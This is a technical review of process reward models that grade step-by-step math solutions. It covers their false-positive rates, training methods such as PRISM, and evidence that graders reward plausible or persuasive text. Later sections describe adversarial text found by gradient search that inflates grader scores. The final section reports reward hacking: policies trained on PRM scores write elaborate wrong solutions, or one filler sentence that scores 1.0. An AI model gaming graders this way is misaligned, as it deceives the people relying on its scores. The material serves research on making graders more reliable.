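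A proof checker can label steps without relying on how plausible they sound. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a formal language in which software can verify a derivation, and labels the step by whether the translation passes. Many of its mistakes are correct steps labeled as wrong. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the method rejects it because the translation refers to the library theorem in a form that Lean doesn't accept. The method could also pass a step that gives a bad reason for a true statement. For example, Lean would accept the 16/64 step if the translation kept only the equation 16/64 = 1/4.

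### Why a doubtful step gets a pass

Most PRMs learn by minimizing cross-entropy. For a step with label y (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and score r, the loss is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Suppose a grader can't tell the steps in a group apart, so it gives them all the same score r, and a share q of them are labelled "right". The average loss over the group is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest when r = q. At that minimum, the score estimates how often such steps are labelled "right". With a cutoff of 0.5, the grader therefore passes a doubtful step whenever most steps that look like it are labelled "right".

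A grader is more likely to pass plausible errors when its training data has many more right steps than wrong ones. Suppose a warning sign appears in 20% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. In balanced data, only 20% of the steps with the sign are right, so the grader rejects them. If there are nine right steps for every wrong one, then among 1,000 steps the sign appears in 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The score for a step with the sign rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and the grader passes it even though the sign is four times as common in wrong steps as in right ones.

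Noisy labels also push a grader towards passing plausible errors if most of the labelling mistakes are wrong approvals. For example, if only 30% of a group of suspicious steps are right, and the labelling method approves all of those and 40% of the rest, then 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of the group is labelled right. That is more than half, so the whole group passes.

Moving the cutoff would undo the effect of imbalance. In the example with nine right steps for each wrong one, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 gives the same verdicts as training on balanced data. But a cutoff can't separate a plausible error from a right step if both score 0.95. Labelling noise can cause this, because it raises the scores of errors that fool the labeller and leaves the scores of obvious errors low. Best-of-N and guided search don't use a cutoff, so only a change in the order of the scores can improve their results.

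Agrawal and colleagues blame imbalance and cross-entropy together for the high false-positive rate, but their results suggest that imbalance explains little of it. When they trained Qwen-PRM-7B further with cross-entropy on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the share of wrong steps it passed fell from 69% to 67%. This isn't conclusive, since a short round of extra training may not undo the effects of the much longer original training.

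### Comparing steps instead of scoring them one by one

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same prefix, one right and one wrong. If the PRM gives them the scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ again squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the right step moves further ahead of the wrong one, and the general level of the two scores makes no difference. Suppose the right step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy would push the second score hard towards 0, even though the two steps share most of their reasoning. PRISM's loss only widens the gap.

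PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000 without new human labels. They sorted the pairs by how much higher the PRM already scored the right step than the wrong one, and trained on the easy pairs first. The table shows how much each part contributed on *PRMBench*.

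| Further training of Qwen-PRM-7B | Wrong steps passed | Right steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy ones first | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy ones first) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

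The pairwise loss helps by itself, and the later steps help a great deal when combined with it. Sorting the pairs adds little. The method also worked on a second PRM, ReasonEval-7B, which then passed 62% of wrong steps, down from 79%, but rejected 14% of right steps, up from 4%.

Part of this gain comes from PRISM being stricter. In 1,000 steps with the proportions of *PRMBench*, PRISM would pass about 31 fewer wrong steps and reject about 70 more correct ones. That may be a good trade for best-of-N, where, according to Agrawal and colleagues' analysis, false positives limit how far more samples can raise accuracy. But strictness doesn't explain the whole gain, because PRISM also had the better trade-off between the two kinds of mistake across different cutoffs.

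The results on *ProcessBench* are weaker. On OlympiadBench problems, the share of first errors located rose from 54.6% to 58.5% by the third round of training, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%, so F1 dropped from 66.7 to 64.8. F1 also dropped slightly on Omni-MATH and hardly changed on the two easier sets.

PRISM also discards every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step above the right one, because Agrawal and colleagues consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. But these misrankings are the mistakes that mislead best-of-N and guided search. PRISM widens the score gap in pairs the PRM already ranks correctly, and can correct the misranked pairs only if that training generalizes to them.

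### Is a correct but premature step a fair negative?

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a solution that states the root of a quadratic equation before doing the simplification. The root is correct, but they count it as an invalid next step because it comes too early.

Whether a step moved up from later in the solution deserves a negative label depends on how much it skips, but a rule that makes every later step a negative ignores this. In the solution of √(x + 2) = x, line 2 is x² − x − 2 = 0 and line 4 is "So x = 2 or x = −1". Moving line 4 up to follow line 2 skips the factoring, but the conclusion still follows, and many competent solvers would write it that way. If line 4 comes directly after the problem statement, nothing yet supports it. Sometimes the order doesn't matter at all, as when a solution works out two independent quantities before adding them.

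The pairwise loss reduces the problem, because it only requires the premature step to score below the actual next step, and both can still pass. But the grader rejected 12.7% of correct steps when the training data included the later steps, up from 7.2% without them. Some of those rejected steps may be ones that skip a line.

PRISM's gains also suggest that it learned more about the order of steps than about mathematics. By the last round of training, its *PRMBench* score for circular logic had risen from 55.0 to 66.0. Circular steps assume a result before deriving it, so they closely resemble the premature steps in the training data. Scores rose by only 0.1 points for contradictions, from 67.4 to 67.5, by one point for traps, and by two for false premises. The score for confident errors fell from 78.5 to 75.6.

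Premature steps are reasonable negatives for a grader that marks proofs, because a claim without support earns no credit in a proof. If the grader is supposed to find false steps, the developer should at least exclude from the negatives any later step that already follows from the prefix.

### Learning from the weakest step or from the outcome

Other methods use final answers, which are cheap to check, but try to avoid the faults of Monte Carlo labels. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Their PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. To compare these estimates with the final answer, they combine them into a weighted average:

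P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

Steps that look worse get more weight. As α approaches 0, P approaches the highest p_t, and as α grows, P approaches the plain average. Taking the highest value failed in their trials because the PRM learned to judge only the last step.

If five steps have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.90, then P is 0.86 with α = 0.2, so the last step dominates. With α = 1, the value in Jia and colleagues' main experiments, P is 0.35, which is closer to the plain average of 0.20 than to the maximum of 0.90. Their main experiments therefore apply the weakest-step principle less strongly than the method's description suggests.

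The method still did better than Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 40.2 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 27.8 for hard Monte Carlo labels and 38.1 for the next best method. That is well below the 56.5 Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The method also can't correct the 16/64 error. Because the final answer is right, the training target marks the solution as error-free, and training pushes the grader to approve every step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers from flawed reasoning break their assumption.

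Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the steps to the answer through conditional probabilities. Their model estimates h_t, the probability that step t is where the solution goes wrong, given that it was sound until then. The probability that it never goes wrong is

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

For a solution with a right answer, the loss is −log S, which lowers every h_t. For one with a wrong answer, the loss raises both the overall probability of failure and the probability that it began at the labelled first error. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the first-error part, accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions to MATH problems fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote. Using a tenth of the first-error labels brought it back to 47.6%. But they define going wrong as reaching a point where the correct answer is out of reach, so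 cancelling the sixes doesn't count as a mistake.

A solution can also recover from an error, which this model doesn't allow. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore give each step two probabilities. The break probability b_t is the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and the repair probability c_t is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If g_t is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

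g_t = g_{t−1}(1 − b_t) + (1 − g_{t−1})c_t.

A right answer no longer implies that every step was right, because the model can fit it with a break and a later repair. But the model can fit a right answer just as well by lowering the break probability, and the 16/64 solution contains no repair.

Gan and colleagues trained on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by their final answers. When they left out the human step labels, average best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but the *ProcessBench* score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. When they left out the final-answer labels instead, the *ProcessBench* score fell to 58.3. Final answers can add to what a PRM learns from step labels, but a developer who relied on best-of-N alone would have concluded that the step labels added almost nothing.

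## What do graders respond to when they miss an error?

PRMs may only recognize text that sounds like reasoning, without checking the reasoning at all. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reaches roughly this conclusion and calls current PRMs "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Tiwari and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation, that rewording a solution changes its score and that breaking its logic does not.

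### Eight ways to edit a solution

GPT-4o edited solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways, four that keep the meaning and four that break it. It also checked that each edit had the intended effect, and researchers inspected cases where the score changed by more than 0.5.

Two PRMs scored the solutions before and after. Qwen-PRM-7B checks for wrong steps, so Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the solution's score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets.

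| Edit | Qwen-PRM-7B | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| *Meaning kept* | | |
| Reword the steps | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make them terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| *Meaning broken* | | |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
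| Add an invented assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Delete the question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

None of the edits that keep the meaning changed the average score by more than 0.04. The effects of the other four edits varied widely. Adding an invented assumption lowered the score by 0.78 under one PRM and 0.15 under the other, and removing the question hardly changed Qwen-PRM-7B's scores.

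The text and summary table in Tiwari and colleagues' paper conflict on how the graders score solutions paired with unrelated questions. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes these solutions, with most score changes near −0.8, while Qwen-PRM-7B largely keeps its high scores. But the table shows a larger drop for Qwen-PRM-7B. It lists a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for Skywork, so at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more, which is too few for a reliable penalty of that size.

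There is a similar conflict over invented assumptions. According to a figure caption, Qwen-PRM-7B misses them, but the table shows a score drop of 0.78. Both could be partly true, because the main text reports that many scores fell by 1 and many others hardly changed. If every score either fell by 1 or stayed the same, 22% of the solutions would have received no penalty.

These conflicts matter because Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs have opposite weaknesses. In the table, Qwen-PRM-7B reacts more strongly than the other PRM to all three edits that make a solution wrong for its question. The fourth edit deletes the question, which doesn't make any step false, so a small change there isn't clearly a fault.

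The Skywork PRM may also react only mildly to invented assumptions because they don't always change the answer. In the paper's example, the edit adds the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20, and the calculation then continues as before. If the answer is still right, a PRM that predicts success should lower its last score only slightly, if at all. By contrast, Qwen-PRM-7B's minimum score falls as soon as it rates one step poorly.

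### What "fluency" would have to mean

The rewording results count against a simple bias towards style, but the test was narrow because none of the edited examples reads badly. For instance, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" became "Add the initial three numbers together", which is just as smooth. The experiment didn't include hesitant wording like that in the hesitant version of line 5 in the √(x + 2) = x problem.

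It also gave good wording little chance to raise the score of a wrong step. Scores can't go below 0, so an average drop of 0.85 is possible only if the original solutions averaged at least 0.85 under Qwen-PRM-7B. If the reworded solutions started from similar scores, they had little room to rise.

Changing the numbers in the question lowered Qwen-PRM-7B's score by 0.85, even though the solution stayed word for word the same. This is harder to reconcile with the claim, because a grader that responded only to how the solution reads would have given it the same score.

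The claim that graders reward fluent but wrong reasoning holds only if "fluency" means a property that the reasoning keeps when it is paraphrased but loses when the question's numbers change. The best candidate is resemblance to a competent derivation, in which each line is the kind that usually comes next. This is plausibility rather than fluency. A grader might reward it because it checks only whether a step agrees with the surrounding text, or whether the step resembles solutions in its training data. It might also try to verify the step but be unable to.

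### Agreement with the rest of the page

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, argue for the first of these. They removed or altered parts of the input and measured how well reward models still chose among several solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for two PRMs. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 7B Qwen model, and the Llama PRM chose among 8 from a 1B Llama model.

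| What the PRM saw | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Llama PRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.5 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 31.1 |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 23.2 |
| *No selection by a PRM* | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Selecting with the Skywork PRM gained only 2.1 points over no selection when it had the full input. Deleting the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. For the Llama PRM, the gain fell by 1.9 points out of 8.2, a slightly larger share.

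The small effect of deleting the question is weak evidence that PRMs don't verify steps, because a grader that did verify them might show the same effect. Solutions usually repeat the numbers they need from the question, and many steps can be checked without it. For example, a grader can confirm that x² − x − 2 factors into (x − 2)(x + 1) without knowing where the expression came from.

Giving PRMs the wrong question did more damage than giving them none, and it made the Llama PRM's selections worse than no selection at all. Xu and colleagues also found that random new numbers in the question strongly disturbed the scores, especially on grade-school problems, which fits the 0.85 drop in the editing experiment. PRMs evidently compare the solution with the question when they are given one.

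Language-model judges also react to incoherence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) put four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning behind answers to factual questions. The share of answers accepted fell from 91% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 24% to 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Tu and colleagues describe this as disrupting fluency, but each added sentence reads smoothly, so the additions disrupt coherence instead.

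A grader should check that each step agrees with the rest of the solution, but this check misses a wrong step that contradicts nothing on the page. Line 5 is such a step, because both 2 and −1 appear in line 4 and nothing written there rules out −1. Relying on this check would help explain why Qwen-PRM-7B passes so many circular steps and missing conditions in *PRMBench*, since neither has to contradict earlier lines. But the model also passes most outright contradictions, so it isn't a dependable consistency checker. It may catch a wrong number in the first line and still miss a changed sign in the middle of the algebra.

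### Resemblance to the training solutions

A PRM that has learned what good solutions look like should do worse on solutions that look different. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary mathematical models, but they didn't help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse.

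Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the grader Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to find out what it responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each responding to a particular kind of input. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than to mathematics. Reasoning models' output also contains passages about the reasoning itself, which standard solutions lack.

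This is the most direct evidence that a PRM attends to surface form, and the editing experiment doesn't contradict it, because that experiment changed words rather than layout. Still, we can't tell from the number of formatting features how much they affect the score. Some may only help the PRM find where a step ends, which any step-level grader needs to do.

Besides unfamiliar form, retracted mistakes could also explain the failure. Reasoning models often try something wrong and then retract it. A PRM is correct to mark the abandoned step as wrong, but under the minimum rule, that mark lowers the score of a solution that recovered.

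Tiwari and colleagues used each PRM's own gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed competition solutions, regardless of the mathematics. For a small Skywork PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, the search found mostly connecting words and formatting. Adding this text raised the average score of eight other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search gained at most 0.07 on the 7B Skywork PRM, and on Qwen-PRM-7B the longest text lowered the average by 0.04. The surface features of mathematical prose can therefore greatly inflate the scores of at least one PRM, but this attack had little effect on the two larger ones, and the test used only eight solutions.

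### Text that the grader finds probable

A grader built on a language model might approve a step because it would have predicted that step itself. This idea comes from research on chat answers rather than mathematics. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) measured how predictable text was by its perplexity, the exponential of surprisal, which is lower for more probable text. Language-model judges gave low-perplexity text higher ratings than human judges did, whether or not the model had written it.

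In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges favor answers from their own model family. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers to general prompts, with no model judging its own text. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support when the judge came from the same family. Judges also assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families.

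When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They present this result as descriptive, not as proof that probability causes the preference. A larger problem was that the judges picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Probability explains only part of judges' behaviour. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges comparing answers in different languages, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squared, that means perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the perplexity gap was the same as between two English answers.

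In mathematics, a grader that prefers probable text would often reach the right verdict, because a sound next step is usually more predictable than a random mistake. It would miss plausible errors, which are also predictable. But a language model can assign a high probability to a step and still rate it as wrong, because predicting the next step is different from predicting whether that step is correct.

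Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, make use of the second one. They write a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that the model gives to the sign. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two signs, the score for the claim that the first error is at step j is

S(j) = log p⁻_j + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺_t.

The score is high if the model assigns high probability to a plus after every step before j and to a minus after step j. Gadetsky and colleagues scored several solutions together and trained a PRM to find the error positions with the highest joint score, without using correct answers or step labels. On *ProcessBench*, the trained PRM was up to 15 points more accurate than the original model applying the same formula to one solution at a time. The largest gains came on the two hardest sets of problems. A general language model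 therefore already contains some information about which steps are wrong, beyond how natural they sound, though a grader may not use it well.

### Explanations lower the bar

Seeing the reasoning behind a wrong answer often makes weak judges less likely to spot the error. Tu and colleagues asked ten models to judge answers to 500 grade-school problems, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of the 30 when it saw only the answer and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o accepted 19 and then 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 9 and then 11.

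The judges had to answer without first working through the problem, so this result probably overstates how easily they are misled in normal use. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to reject many more wrong answers. But every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the models that wrote solutions.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what kind of explanation misleads judges. Its 14 judges assessed answers to questions about images, and the explanation changed while each answer stayed the same. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain one and 29.9% with a deliberately persuasive one. Because the questions were about images, the findings may not carry over fully to mathematics.

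The judges also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6% with either kind. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from its willingness to reject, c:

d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right)

c = ½[z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)]

Here R_wrong and R_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 on average and left d′ about the same. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well, but they approved answers more readily.

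The judges accepted more wrong answers because the explanations supported those particular answers. Empty, generic explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. Across 41 persuasion techniques, the more rhetorical ones had no greater effect than the plainer ones. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

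Persuasive wording has a small effect in mathematics too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added appeals such as flattery or claims of expert approval to wrong solutions and had 14 models score them out of 5. For four of the models, the average increase among cases where the score rose ranged from 0.9% to 3.6%, depending on the kind of appeal. The largest increase for any of these models on a set of problems was 8%. Appeals to pity raised the score in only 7 of 24 cases.

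The high scores that wrong solutions receive without persuasive wording are more worrying than the small increases it causes. Qwen2.5-72B gave wrong solutions to MATH problems an average of 3.48 out of 5 without persuasion, though some of that may be fair credit for correct steps. The most effective appeal raised the average to only 3.59.

### Lack of skill, or lack of checking?

Some graders miss errors that they can find when pointed to the right step. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had approved every step, and had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow. They showed three judges the solution up to that step and asked whether the step was logical. GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the planted errors, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%. DeepSeek accepted the fewest, but it also rejected 29.6% of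 the original, sound steps, compared with 10% to 11% for the other two.

GPT-4.1 passes about 86% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, far more than in the other test. The gap suggests that difficulty matters a great deal, although the errors in *Hard2Verify* also arose naturally and the two tests present the steps differently.

Attention also affects whether graders catch errors. When Mittal and Arike gave the judges whole solutions and asked where the error was, o4-mini located it correctly 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek 55.8%. All three judges flagged an error in at least 40% of the solutions that had none.

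The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of the solutions, the judges still gave the shortened solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Smooth text on either side of a gap may hide it, or the judges may fill in the missing steps themselves.

Lack of skill can't explain every miss, because a persuasive explanation can lead judges to accept wrong answers even to questions they can usually answer themselves. Cai and colleagues included easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation, but 77% when they saw a persuasive one.

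### Why a similar model misses the same errors

A policy writes a wrong step because it assigns that step a high probability. A grader built from the same model, or from one with similar training data, is likely to do the same. If the policy squares both sides of an equation and doesn't check for the false solutions this can add, a grader that redoes the work may skip the check too.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake 90% of the time on one problem and 10% of the time on each of nine others, for an average error rate of 18%. It then checks each step by redoing it, and approves the step if the result is the same.

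In one pass through the ten problems, the model makes 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8 mistakes on average. When it grades its own work, it repeats, and so approves, an average of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9 of them, or half. A different model with the same overall error rate, but whose difficult problems were unrelated to the first model's, would approve only 18%. The two graders are equally skilled overall, but the first is least reliable on the problem the model gets wrong most often.

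In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems from nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and then judge solutions written by themselves, by models from the same family and by models from other families. Among 21 models, the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it passed wrong solutions from itself or its own family. Better solvers passed slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families than weaker solvers did.

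Lu and colleagues also calculated how much each grader could help if the policy kept trying until the grader accepted a solution:

gain = precision − accuracy of the policy,

with precision counted over whole solutions. The gain was smallest when models judged their own work and largest across families. It also shrank as the solutions of the two models became more alike, which is what shared errors would produce.

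Self-checking may also bring little gain because a model that has already checked its work may have removed the errors it can detect. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Earlier checking could explain part of the result for self-checking, but it doesn't explain as easily why similarity between two different models matters.

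The test judges whole solutions by their final answers, so a solution that contains an error but still reaches the right answer counts as correct. It also uses prompted general models rather than PRMs, and training on step labels could make a PRM less like the model it started from. The risk still applies to common set-ups. For example, the Skywork PRMs that Xu and colleagues tested are built on Qwen 2.5 and ranked solutions from a Qwen 2.5 mathematics model.

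Adding more graders helps less when they all have the same blind spots. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a paper on training models with automatic graders, cites a result by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine judges carried only as much information as about two independent votes, because the judges made the same mistakes on the same items. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

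## What happens when a model is selected or trained on these scores?

False positives tend to do more damage than false negatives, though how much more depends on the grader. A wrong solution that passes may become the final answer or an example that the policy learns from, whereas the developer can usually sample another solution if the grader rejects a right one.

### The limit of best-of-N

Take a grader that simply passes or rejects whole solutions. Suppose that a share p of the policy's solutions to a problem are right. The grader passes a share a of the wrong solutions (its solution-level FPR) and rejects a share b of the right ones (its miss rate). Of all the samples, p(1 − b) are right and pass, and (1 − p)a are wrong and pass. If the developer picks at random among those that pass, the chance of picking a right one is

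L = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

L doesn't depend on the number of samples, N. Sampling more only raises the chance that at least one solution passes, which is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q, the denominator of L, is the chance that a single solution passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, multiplies this chance by L to get the success rate of a system that gives no answer when the grader rejects everything. As N grows, the success rate approaches L but never exceeds it.

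Agrawal and colleagues state two special cases as a theorem. If the grader never rejects a right solution (b = 0), the limit is p / (p + (1 − p)a), which is below 1 whenever a is above 0. If it never passes a wrong solution (a = 0), the limit is 1 for any b below 1. They conclude that false positives limit how much success is possible, while false negatives only delay it.

That conclusion holds only when a is 0. Otherwise L depends on the ratio a/(1 − b), so both kinds of error lower it. With p = 0.3, a = 0.2 and b = 0, L is 68%. It falls to 52% if a doubles to 0.4, or if a stays at 0.2 and b rises to 0.5.

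A one-point rise in the false positive rate, a, still lowers the limit more than a one-point rise in the false negative rate, b. A small rise in a has the same effect as a rise in b (1 − b)/a times as large. For a grader that passes 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, that ratio is 9. If the grader still passes 90% of right solutions but passes 60% of wrong ones, the ratio is only 1.5.

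### From step rates to the limit

The published rates mostly count steps. To turn them into a limit, assume that a solution passes only if all its T steps pass, that the grader judges each step independently, and that a wrong solution has exactly one wrong step. If the grader passes right steps at rate t and wrong steps at rate f, a right solution passes with probability t^T and a wrong one with probability t^(T−1) × f. Dividing the second by the first gives

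a/(1 − b) = f/t,

so the length cancels. The table applies this to the *PRMBench* rates that Agrawal and colleagues report, for a policy that is right 30% of the time. The last two columns assume ten-step solutions.

| Grader | f/t | Limit of best-of-N | Right solutions passed | Average samples until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 0.73 | 37% | 62% | 2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 0.59 | 42% | 16% | 9 |
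| PRISM | 0.54 | 44% | 26% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 46% | 15% | 10 |
| GenPRM-7B | 0.50 | 46% | 0.2% | about 1,000 |

Under these assumptions, Qwen-PRM-7B can raise accuracy from 30% to at most 37%. PRISM, the same model retrained on pairs of steps, can reach 44%. GenPRM-7B has a slightly higher limit than PRISM, but it rejects so many right steps that a developer would need about 1,000 samples to get one that passes. To reach 90% accuracy, a grader that passes 95% of right steps would have to pass fewer than 5% of wrong ones.

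False positives compound over the steps of a guided search. Suppose nine out of ten candidate steps are correct at every point, and the policy never recovers from a wrong one. Without a grader, 35% of ten-step solutions would be correct. Choosing at random among the steps the grader passes would raise this to 46% with Qwen-PRM-7B and 56% with PRISM.

### Where the assumptions break

Problems differ in difficulty, which lowers the limit. If p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0 on the other half, the average is still 0.3, but Qwen-PRM-7B's limit drops from 37% to 34%. The effect can be large in practice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

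On such problems, a pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct. With p = 0.01, Qwen-PRM-7B's limit is 1.4%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly argues that, when collecting training data, the more attempts a policy needs before a solution passes, the more likely that solution is a false positive. A developer who keeps sampling on the hardest problems until something passes will therefore collect many false positives.

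Wrong solutions often contain more than one wrong step. If there are two and the grader judges them independently, the ratio becomes (f/t)² and Qwen-PRM-7B's limit rises to 45%. But the second error often follows from the first, and a grader that accepted the first will probably accept the second too, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

Iyengar shows that when the grader gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the limit is the share of solutions at the very top of the score range that are right. This can be higher than the limit for a pass-or-fail grader if few wrong solutions get top scores. If the most convincing wrong solutions outscore the right ones, the limit can be lower than p, and sampling more then makes the results worse.

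Zhang, Shan and colleagues observed a plateau and a decline on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With an ordinary PRM, accuracy barely changed, from 54.2% with 8 samples to 54.6% with 128, although the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 73.8% to 90.2%. With the version of their own PRM without first-error labels, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128.

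Adding judges doesn't always help either. A majority vote lowers the limit if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong solutions by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar found that this happens on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improves on Qwen-PRM-7B by up to 33% in best-of-N and 22% in guided search, with especially large gains when the policy was a Llama model rather than a Qwen one. These results suggest that PRISM is more useful for search, but the MATH-500 tests covered only 100 problems. The results also don't test the theorem directly, because they chose answers by a weighted vote, adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer. The right answer can win such a vote even if the grader passes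 most wrong solutions, as long as the wrong solutions reach different answers.

### Training on the scores alone

Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so p and a stay fixed, but training makes high-scoring solutions more common, including wrong ones. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, training maximizes the policy's average score minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best policy multiplies each step's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the step's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.05 and a wrong step scores 0.1 more than a right one, the odds shift towards the wrong step by a factor of e², or about 7.

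Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition. They used the PRM's score as the only reward and trained with GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

When a policy was trained on scores from a 1.5B Skywork PRM, its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate wrong solutions. With Qwen-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

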